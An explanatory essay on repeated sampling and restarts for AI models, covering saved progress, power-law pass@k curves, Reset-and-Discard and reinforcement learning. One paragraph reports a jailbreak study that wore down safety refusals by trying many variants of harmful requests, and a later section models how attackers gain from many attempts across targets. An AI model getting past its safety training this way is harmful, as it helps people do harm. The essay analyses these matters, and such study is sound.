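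This makes the figure of 256 attempts less reliable. A success rate of 1 in 256 on eight-hour tasks could mean that the model has that chance of solving each task. It could also mean that the model always solves one task in 256 and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts would not help.

When Zhao used the repeated runs to remove the differences between tasks, the remaining hazard seemed to rise for many of the best models. This was true of all five frontier models in the older of METR's two data releases, and of three of the five that could be analysed the same way in the newer one. But the result is fragile. It held for none of ten frontier models in the newer release when the analysis included only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

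It also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a model repeatedly multiplies a number by one list entry and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tried 100 problems eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

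On these chains, doubling the length lowered the success rate by more than squaring it would. Real software tasks may behave differently, since a longer task doesn't always start with a longer prompt. But extrapolating from short tasks could easily underestimate how many attempts a long one needs.

### What saved progress changes

So far, every failed attempt has started over from the beginning. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8^20, or 1.15%, so a success takes about 87 attempts on average. Even if each attempt stops at its first mistake, that adds up to about 430 tries at individual steps. If something can check each step and save the correct result, each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, and the whole task takes 25.

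If a task has n steps and each try at a step succeeds with probability p, an agent needs an average of (1/p)^n full attempts when it can't save its progress, or n/p tries at individual steps when it can. The number of full attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the number of tries at individual steps grows in proportion to it. For forty steps with an 80% success rate, the agent needs about 7,500 full attempts without saving, or 50 tries at individual steps with it.

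Saving progress helps weak models most. Without saving, a model that gets 60% of steps right needs about 27,000 attempts to finish a twenty-step task, while a model that gets 95% right needs fewer than three. With saving, the weaker model needs 33 step-tries and the stronger one needs 21, so the weaker model does about 60% more work instead of making thousands of times more attempts.

The check at each step doesn't need to be perfect. If it accepts one in ten bad steps, an accepted step is right 97.6% of the time, and all twenty steps are right about 61% of the time. A final test would catch the failed chains, and repeating the whole chain once or twice would usually produce a correct one.

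Saving progress can't fix a step that the model has almost no chance of getting right. If nineteen steps each succeed 80% of the time and the last succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the task takes about 10,000 tries at individual steps with saving, and about 694,000 attempts from the start without it. If the chance of success on the last step is zero, no run gets past it with or without saving, as can happen when models stall partway through a simulated network attack.

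Two experiments suggest that the advantage is real, though smaller than in this idealised chain. Zhao posed the second half of the 48-step arithmetic problems as a new task, starting from the correct midpoint value, and the error rate fell back to that of a short task. But someone had to supply a midpoint value known to be correct, which is often the hard part.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a small model monitored a coding agent and flagged runs that seemed likely to fail. The agent then started again, with or without access to the code changes from the abandoned run. Using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, the agent resolved 66.6% of issues without restarts, 66.8% when it restarted from nothing, and 71.8% when it restarted with access to the old changes. Even unverified changes from a run that seemed likely to fail were therefore worth keeping.

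### Abandoning a run partway through

In the half-life model, a run that is still on track is never worth abandoning, because a fresh run would have to get through the same remaining steps and the earlier ones too. A run is worth continuing even when nobody can tell whether it is on track. Halfway through the eight-hour task, the weaker model's run has a 1 in 16 chance of still being on track and, if it is, a 1 in 16 chance of finishing. Its overall chance of success is therefore 1 in 256, the same as a fresh run's, but it has only four hours of work left. Restarting early makes sense only if there is some way to tell which runs have already failed.

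Early signs of failure are weak in coding agents. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs on real software issues, from four combinations of model and agent software. They tested several predictors on what an agent had done in its first 20,000 tokens. None distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same issue much better than chance, although agents had executed tests by then in 88% of the runs in the main dataset. The predictors did somewhat better across different issues, mainly because some issues are easier than others.

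The team then replayed the records under fixed token budgets. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, for example, a run stopped after 20,000 leaves 55,000 for its replacement. Letting every run continue solved more issues and used fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule. Using a predictor to choose which runs to stop was up to two percentage points better than stopping the same share at random, but almost all of the gain came from letting runs on easy issues continue.

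This is evidence against cutting runs short on a tight budget. It doesn't count against letting each run finish, testing the result and then starting another, which can continue for as long as the money lasts. But the same records suggest that this strategy also has a limit, because attempts at the same issue mostly had the same outcome. On a scale from 0 (attempts at the same issue are no more alike than attempts at different issues) to 1 (attempts at the same issue always end the same way), the four settings scored between 0.71 and 0.82.

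Agent runs do have good moments to restart. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent eight times on each of 150 software issues. It solved 77 issues every time and never solved 28. From the issues with mixed results, they took 47 failed runs, restored the computer's state at many points in each, and had the agent continue repeatedly from each point to measure how often it succeeded. Restarting from scratch at the point where the measured chance of success had collapsed raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%.

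Finding that point took about 331 continuations per run, far more work than trying the issue again. Asking a strong language model to read the record and mark the first mistake takes less work, but restarting at the marked step lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 points. At about two thirds of the marked steps the team tested, the agent's chances of success hadn't dropped at all.

Jain and Vedam show that restarting the runs flagged by a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how often the replacement runs succeed. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs would succeed, and that the monitor correctly classifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It stops 45 bad runs and 5 good ones, which leaves 45 successes. If none of the 50 replacements succeeds, the total stays at 45. If 80% of them succeed, it rises to 85. Restarting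 doesn't help if the monitor is detecting issues the agent can't solve, because the replacements fail too.

Their own experiments show how hard it is to establish a gain. They made 194 runs on 19 issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. In one setting, restarting seemed to raise one model's score by 2.3 points, but the whole effect came from a single failed run. The same rule lowered a second model's score by 42 points. They also compared restarting with continuing for each issue and decision time. None of the 103 comparisons favored either choice with statistical confidence, so the question remains open for individual issues.

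### Finding an idea and carrying it out

To prove something hard, a model has to find an idea and then turn it into a complete argument. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) treats these two steps separately. It assumes that the AI model has a constant chance of finding a workable strategy in each block of computing time, and that carrying out the strategy then takes some number of blocks.

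If the model can complete every strategy in the block where it finds it, continuing and restarting are equally good, as with random guesses at a lock's combination. If a strategy works at once or not at all, many short attempts are better, since a long run can get stuck with a strategy it can't complete. If strategies are rare and take time to complete, a single long run is best. For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a strategy in each block, and the proof takes three blocks, including the one where it finds the strategy. One run of eight blocks can succeed if the model finds the strategy in any of the first six, which happens about 6% of the time. Two runs of four blocks have only four such blocks in total, so the chance of success falls to about 4%, and eight runs of one block never succeed.

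Hasan and colleagues measured the second part by giving models a correct strategy of at most 25 words. They used 57 olympiad-level problems, with three runs per problem and up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens per run. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of the 171 runs within one block, so its difficulty was almost entirely in finding the strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight.

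They then compared continuing an unfinished run for one more block with starting a new run. The table shows the average number of solved runs each rule lost per decision point, compared with making the better choice for each problem.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 |

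Except for Muse's, these differences are small for a sample of 171 runs, but those for GPT-5.5 and Opus fit the theory. Muse's result probably has another cause as well. In 38 of its 171 unaided runs, the model found no more gaps in its own proof and stopped without ever having produced a valid proof, so more time would not have helped those runs.

In steel rolling, a run has to continue for a while before restarting is worthwhile. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, write programs to control a simulated rolling mill. In each iteration, the model proposed strategies, wrote a program and received detailed results from the simulator. Across 52 independent runs, there were 730 iterations in total. Half of the runs produced their best program by the fourth iteration, but on average the best program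 came at the eighth.

For a fixed total budget, runs of 10 or 20 iterations did about as well as the best mix of run lengths the team found in hindsight. Single-iteration runs, which are pure repeated sampling, fell clearly behind as the budget grew, and runs of 30 iterations also did worse. The team then used the cutoff formula to estimate how many iterations it takes to reach a given score, and simulated the 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 schedule with units of one, three and five iterations. A simple handwritten program scored 41.

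| Target score | Best cutoff | Restart at best cutoff | Restart every 30 | Schedule, unit of 1 | Schedule, unit of 3 | Schedule, unit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 21 | 20.2 | 33.7 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 19 | 76.0 | 140.0 | 214.1 | 138.1 | 110.8 |

The schedule worked about as well as theory predicts if its shortest runs were long enough to be useful. With a unit of one iteration, it used too much of the budget on runs that were too short to improve anything. In a real test of the schedule with a unit of five, 14 of 15 runs improved on their first program. The other run scored 50 with its first working program, close to the best result in the test, so luck at the start also mattered.

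To help, a restart also has to get rid of whatever the failed run was stuck on. Illouz (2026) shows this in *Resample the Answer* with the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver with a few million parameters that isn't a language model. The model repeatedly updates a draft answer and a separate reasoning state without randomness, so a plain restart repeats the same failure. It failed 141 of 1,000 hard sudokus. Letting the failed runs continue recovered 74% of them, but doing the same on a set of other pencil puzzles recovered only 16% of failures.

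Restarting up to 16 times with a random draft answer recovered 88% and 40%. Continuing the old run with a randomised draft did about as well, at 89% and 34%, but randomising its reasoning state hardly helped, so the wrong draft was evidently keeping the solver stuck. With up to 64 restarts, accuracy on the sudokus rose from 85.9% to 99.4% for only about twice the computation, because the model's own check rejected nearly all wrong grids and no correct ones. Language models seldom repeat a run exactly, but a restart that includes the old run's notes may also carry over its mistake.

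### Searches and long jobs

A task looks like a restartable search if success depends on an idea that might come early, the model can finish soon after having it, and a reliable check confirms the result. Olympiad proofs are like this for GPT-5.5 but less so for Opus, so whether a task is a search or a long job can depend on the model. More tasks will often be long jobs for a weaker model, because it takes longer to carry out an idea even when it has one.

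One long, coherent run is better than repeated attempts when the agent spends much of its effort learning about its surroundings, such as an unfamiliar code base, because it would have to learn all of it again on each new attempt. Restarting then wastes a lot of effort unless somebody can divide the job into steps and check each one. An operator who can do this can get much more out of a weak model than you would expect from its success rate on whole attempts, but the operator is then supplying some of the skill that the model lacks.

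## How chances of success are spread across problems

A model may solve one problem in half its attempts and another in one attempt in a million. The share of problems that repeated sampling solves depends on how these chances vary across the set, mostly on how many are close to zero. Researchers worked this out after a 2024 experiment in which the share of solved problems kept rising over thousands of attempts, but far more slowly than expected from the formula for a single problem.

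### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on five sets of problems. They took 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, which contain school and competition mathematics with known final answers. MiniF2F-MATH has problems whose proofs a computer can check, CodeContests has competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite has real software issues. Two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt was a whole run of a coding agent.

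GPT-4o beat these models on every set when each had one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts all three overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Some of the steepest gains came from even smaller models. Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of the CodeContests problems to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% of the MATH problems to 57%. The 57% counts every problem where at least one attempt reached the right final answer, so it may include lucky guesses. The team checked the reasoning in 105 correct solutions and found that over 90% were sound, but those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, whose problems are easier than those in MATH.

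Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the gains were only usable with a verifier that could identify correct answers. On MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the team picked answers without knowing which were right, using majority vote or a model trained to score answers, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

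For most models and tasks, a simple formula described the curves well:

pass@k ≈ exp(−m·k^(−r))

Here m and r are positive numbers fitted to each curve. Once most problems have been solved, the formula gives an unsolved share of approximately m·k^(−r), a power law. The formula fit some curves only loosely, most visibly the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Within a family of models, the curves had about the same shape but started at different points, so a given improvement required multiplying the number of attempts by roughly the same factor for small and large models.

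### Why the average falls so slowly

A power law is surprising here because the chance that k attempts at one problem all fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in the recorded attempts that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, and that only the average over problems followed a power law.

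Their explanation is that the easy problems get solved first. If all problems were equally hard, every round of attempts would solve the same fraction of those that remain. When difficulty varies, the problems left after each round are harder on average, so the fraction solved shrinks.

The *Beta distribution* makes this exact. It is a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b. The density of problems with success chance p is proportional to

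p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

and the average chance is a/(a + b). A smaller a puts more problems close to zero. Now suppose that every problem has had j attempts. A problem with chance p is still unsolved with probability (1 − p)^j, so the density of the remaining problems is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b+j−1). This is another Beta distribution, with b + j in place of b. The next attempt therefore solves a fraction a/(a + b + j) of what is left, and the unsolved share after k attempts is a product:

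U(k) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

For large j, each factor is close to 1 − a/j. The logarithm of the product is then roughly −a(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) plus a constant, and the sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of k. So

U(k) ≈ C·k^(−a)

with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions.

A weak model with a = 0.3 and b = 10 succeeds on 2.9% of single attempts. The table compares it with a model that has the same 2.9% chance on every problem.

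| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, chances vary | Unsolved, all chances 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 81% | 74% |
| 100 | 48% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 25% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 12% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 6% | 0 |

From about a hundred attempts on, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of problems left unsolved, because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2. After a hundred failed attempts at a problem, the next attempt has on average a 0.27% chance of solving it, down from 2.9% on the first attempt.

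Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *When More Sampling Hurts*). Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a Beta distribution to the curves from *Large Language Monkeys* and found that the exponent a was typically about 0.35, so a halving takes about seven times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues estimate a at 0.12 for the software issues of SWE-bench Lite, where a halving would take more than 300 times as many attempts.

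The result extends beyond the Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent a if the density near p = 0 behaves like p^(a−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. Easy problems therefore don't affect the exponent. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof to show that the unsolved share falls faster than any power law if near-zero chances of success are rare enough.

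An example of this had already appeared in safety research. An earlier team had *jailbroken* several models, getting past their safety training by trying many variations of each harmful request. For most of the models, the share of the 159 requests that the model still refused fell as a power law with the number of variations tried. For Llama 3 8B it fell faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

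Power laws of this sort also can't continue forever on a real benchmark, because a benchmark has a finite number of problems. Once only the hardest solvable problem is left, the failure rate falls exponentially again. The power law describes the range that people have measured, which was four orders of magnitude in the number of samples in *Large Language Monkeys*.

### Problems that stay out of reach

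A Beta distribution has every problem solved eventually. Suppose instead that a share z of the problems has a chance of zero and the rest follow the Beta distribution. Then

U(k) ≈ z + (1 − z)·C·k^(−a)

and the solved share can never exceed 1 − z. If a fifth of the problems are out of reach in the example above, the unsolved share is 59% after 100 attempts, 40% after 1,000, 30% after 10,000 and 25% after 100,000. It never drops below 20%.

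It is hard to see such a ceiling coming. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the unsolved share in this example falls by a quarter, which is almost exactly what a pure power law with an exponent of 0.12 would give. So a low exponent such as the one on SWE-bench Lite could mean very slow progress without limit, or ordinary progress towards a ceiling. The two possibilities have very different implications for somebody with a budget of a million attempts, and 250 attempts per issue can't settle which is right. (The same problem affects forecasts of pass@k from small tests.)

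How many problems a model fails to solve even after many attempts depends on the kind of problem as well as the model. Singh and Singh (2026, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*) re-examined the published attempts from *Large Language Monkeys*. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had failed all 10,000 attempts on 2 of 128 MATH problems, but on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. They warn that zero observed successes do not show that the chance of success is zero.

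Grading errors may also explain some of the zeros, so a benchmark can understate how many problems a model can solve. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the official tests, and for 35 of the problems at least one correct solution failed. On GSM8K, the only problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved had a wrong answer in the answer key.

A language model's chance of solving a problem is almost never zero, because every token has some probability and so any text can come up, including a correct solution. (Many operators cut off the least likely tokens, which does make some texts impossible.) But the chance can be extremely small. If a solution is one particular string of 100 tokens, and a program picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the string comes up about once in 50,000^100 tries, or about 10^470. A billion tries a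 second since the Big Bang would total about 4 × 10^26.

A trained model does far better than random typing. If it gives each correct token in a 100-token string a 50% chance, it produces the whole string about once in 10^30 attempts. At 90% per token, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and at 95%, about once in 170. Most problems also have many correct solutions, which further raises the chance of success. A modest gain in ability can therefore turn a practically unsolvable problem into one that a few hundred attempts will solve.

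"Zero" is best read as "far below one divided by the number of attempts anyone will pay for". If a problem has a one-in-a-billion chance of success per attempt, someone who pays for 10,000 attempts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving it, which is effectively zero. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark that asks models for all the explanations that fit a set of observations, similarly notes that when a model concentrates its answers on a few explanations, finding the rest by sampling is possible in principle but can take an astronomical number of attempts. Changing the probabilities themselves helps, for instance through a different prompt or a better model.

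Better models have solved problems that seemed out of reach for earlier ones, even with repeated sampling. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 made another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had already failed 32 times, and solved none. Based on runs from all the models Epoch had tested, the article estimated that the models could likely solve less than 70% of the set. By September 2026, newer models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The earlier estimate may well have been right for the 2025 models it covered.

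### Two heavy tails that look the same

Let T be the number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem. The chance that T exceeds k is the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts, C·k^(−a). The same formula described the solvers that occasionally got stuck for millions of steps. As with those solvers, the average of T is infinite when a is at or below 1, even though each problem has a finite average of 1/p.

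Restarts eliminated the solvers' long runs because those runs came from bad luck on a single problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, however, the long searches come from problems that are hard for the model. Restarting doesn't help with these, because every attempt is already a fresh start with the same tiny chance of success as the last.

As with METR's tasks, repeated attempts at the same problem can show where the spread in success rates comes from. Bay and Yearick analyzed records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempting each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate barely changed between sessions. On the 0-to-1 scale of likeness on which coding agents scored 0.71 to 0.82, differences between problems accounted for about 0.40 and differences between sessions for less than 0.001. So for short mathematics answers, nearly all the spread in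 success rates comes from differences between problems, not sessions.

Both tails can appear at once when agents work on long tasks, but a cutoff can help only with the tail caused by unlucky runs.

### Reset-and-Discard

If a search is long because of the particular problem, the operator can switch to another one. Meir and colleagues propose a method for this called *Reset-and-Discard*. The operator gives every problem in the set one attempt, sets aside those the model has solved, and repeats this with the remaining problems until the budget runs out. They compare this method with staying on each problem until the model solves it.

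Switching to a new problem after a failure works because the failure is evidence that the old problem is hard. In the example with a = 0.3 and b = 10, the next attempt has a 2.9% chance of solving a new problem, but a 0.27% chance of solving one that has already been tried 100 times without success. As long as new problems are available, trying one is a better use of money. Meir and colleagues prove that switching after every attempt is best for any spread of difficulty, though it would make no difference if all problems were equally hard.

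With a large supply of problems, the gap between the two methods grows with the total number of attempts, t. When a model keeps trying each problem until it solves it, the number solved grows only as t^a, where a is below 1. At a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts solve only twice as many problems, because sooner or later a nearly impossible problem uses up most of the attempts. With Reset-and-Discard, the number solved grows in proportion to t, so ten times as many attempts solve ten times as many problems.

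The team tested this by replaying recorded attempts in different orders. Given 1,319 attempts on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81% with Reset-and-Discard and 34% by staying with each problem. On the 164 Python problems from the Codex paper, the figures were 64% and 9%. On SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard reduced the number of attempts the agent needed from 3,340 to 95 to solve 5% of the issues, and from 16,165 to 922 to solve 25%. Over the whole range, the method used 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

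These savings are large partly because the alternative keeps trying hopeless problems until the budget runs out. Most people would give up much sooner, and the advantage over someone who moves on after five or ten attempts would be smaller. The method also assumes that switching problems takes no time or effort and that all problems are worth the same. An agent that has to learn an unfamiliar code base each time would spend time and effort on every switch.

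Verifier errors reduce the benefit but don't eliminate it. When the team simulated a verifier that accepted a quarter of the wrong answers on GSM8K and rejected 5% of the right ones, Reset-and-Discard still led by 77% to 68% after the first round. Both methods ended at 90% instead of 99% because each wrongly accepted answer permanently removed a problem from the set.

Reset-and-Discard solves the easy problems sooner, but after enough rounds both methods have solved the same problems, and those with a near-zero chance of success remain unsolved. Meir and colleagues suggest giving the problems the small model leaves unsolved to a larger one.

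### Any target or one chosen target

The same reasoning applies to attackers, with targets in place of problems. A criminal who wants ransom money may not care which of ten thousand companies pays it, but a spy who wants the files of a single ministry has to succeed against that ministry.

The first kind of attacker can switch targets after every failure. If there are plenty of targets, each attempt succeeds with the average chance over all targets, E[p], so the expected number of attempts is 1/E[p]. The second kind must keep trying the same target, which takes 1/p attempts on average if that target's chance of success is p. Averaged over all possible targets, this is E[1/p], which is never smaller than 1/E[p] and can be much larger. With the Beta distribution from before, the first attacker needs 34 attempts on average, while the second attacker's average is infinite. The table shows how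 many attempts each needs to reach a given chance of success.

| Chance of success | Any target will do | One chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 88 |
| 90% | 78 | about 20,800 |
| 99% | 156 | about 45 million |

An attacker who will take any target and one who needs a particular target require similar numbers of attempts for a 50% chance of success. To be fairly sure of success, the second attacker needs more attempts than the first, because the chosen target may be one of the hard ones. If a fifth of all targets are out of reach, the first attacker needs 43 attempts on average instead of 34, a small increase, but the second can't get above an 80% chance however many attempts they make.

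A weak model that can be run many times is therefore most useful to attackers who don't care which target they hit. A stronger model is more useful to someone with a fixed target, since it may raise the chance of success against that target. Average pass@k on a benchmark is the chance of success against a single target chosen at random, so it can look reassuringly low even when an attacker with many targets would already be succeeding regularly.

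Even an attacker with a single target organisation may have many routes in, since a break-in through any of its servers, programs or employees might be enough. If there are twenty independent routes whose chances of success follow the same distribution, a hundred attempts, five on each route, succeed 92% of the time, compared with 52% for a hundred attempts on one route. Real routes into one organisation are probably not independent, because the same people defend them all and may strengthen every defence after one failed attempt. Spreading attempts over unrelated organisations reduces this problem, but the attacker then has to spend time finding and studying each new target.

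Defenders can also use this spread by running the same model on their own systems first and fixing every flaw it finds, which removes the easy targets. After 1,000 defensive attempts at each flaw in the example, a quarter of the flaws would remain, but an attacker with the same model would need about 3,400 attempts on average to exploit the first of them, up from 34. A stronger or different model might still exploit some of the remaining flaws easily.

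## Experiments in mathematics and code: more samples or a better model

The weak models in *Large Language Monkeys* outperformed a stronger one by making far more attempts. Any correct answer counted, even if nobody could have identified it among the wrong ones. Other experiments have compared weaker and stronger models given the same computing power, and have examined what happens when the verifier makes mistakes.

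### Equal computing power for a small and a large model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model with about 14 times as many parameters, on 500 competition problems from MATH. The large model gave one answer to each problem, while the small one could use the computing power saved by its size for extra work. In one setup, a second model scored the steps of many candidate solutions. In another, the small model repeatedly revised its own answers, which it needed special training to do.

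The size of the saving depends on how much people use the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token the model reads, and writing takes about two per parameter for each token it produces. A model with M times as many parameters multiplies both costs by M. Let R be the number of tokens the model will ever write, divided by the number it trained on. For the same total, the small model can then write

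M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as much text as the large one. With M at 14, this is 258 times as much if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79, and 16 times if R is 22. Snell and colleagues tested all three cases.

They sorted the problems into five groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the easier groups, the small model with extra computation usually beat the large model, especially when R was low. The large model usually won on the hardest groups or when R was high. Extra computation helped the small model very little on the hardest problems. The team used the difficulty measurements to choose the best method for each group, but the budgets don't include the 2,048 attempts per problem that those measurements required.

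Someone who downloads a finished model pays nothing for its training, so only the cost of running it matters. The small model then gets about 14 attempts for each one by the large model, far fewer than 258. With 14 attempts, a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes a 77% chance of succeeding at least once, but a 1% chance becomes only 13%. The larger budgets apply to a developer deciding what to train.

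### Base models against their reinforcement-trained versions

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers often train it further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. This can greatly raise the success rate on a single attempt. But if the trained model only finds answers that the base model would have reached in a few hundred attempts, someone with the base model and a verifier can get the same answers without the extra training.

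In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, then overtook them on every set. With 128 attempts on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version. One trained model lost its lead even though it was nearly 30 points ahead with a single attempt. The team found the same pattern in programming and problems with images.

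*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the lines cross because training makes a model almost certain to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. Training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the base model's average is higher from seven attempts onward. At 128 attempts, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 56%.

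Rare successes can disappear because they seldom come up during training. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a 2% chance of success, all eight fail 85% of the time, leaving no correct solution to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses at large k come mostly from such borderline problems.

Yue and colleagues found a different result for *distillation*, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation can therefore raise a weak model's limits by training it on solutions it would hardly ever have found by itself.

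### Replies to the finding

One objection is that base models often reach the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a reinforcement-trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The trained model showed no improvement over its base on Minerva, and little on two easier problem sets.

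An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in that experiment, and it made mistakes even though the team had it check each solution several times. Yue and colleagues had also read some solutions themselves. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. Luck also can't explain the programming results, since a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Luck probably explains much of the base model's lead on AIME at large sample counts, but not the whole pattern.

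Another reply is that reinforcement learning does add abilities, but losses elsewhere hide them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its average success rate on two hard sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

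The researchers also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The overall decline seems to depend partly on which problems the training uses.

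Longer training may also help. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that the base model can't reach even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from this method shrank after thousands of training steps, and that the model sometimes got worse.

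The broadest check so far finds few new abilities. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 reinforcement-trained models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. The starting models had already learned to reason at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. Yang divided each gain in single-attempt success into three parts:

- *finishing*, which means giving an answer before the token limit;
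- *reliability*, which means being right more often once finished;
- *reach*, which means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. With enough room to finish, reliability accounted for most of the gain. Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. (For the ProRL model it would be 6.7 points if problems that the starting model never solved, but didn't always finish, also counted as out of reach.)

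Yang then examined 121 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. The starting models solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. On another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and on 9 the models' answers differed only in form. Only the remaining three were real gains in physics. On a smaller scale, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model, within 64 attempts, solved all 29 school mathematics problems that training had apparently fixed.

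*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model needs some added structure in its training to learn from problems it has never solved. But two of the models that Yang tested, QuestA and KnowRL, had trained with such structure in the form of hints, and their net reach was still at most 1.8 points.

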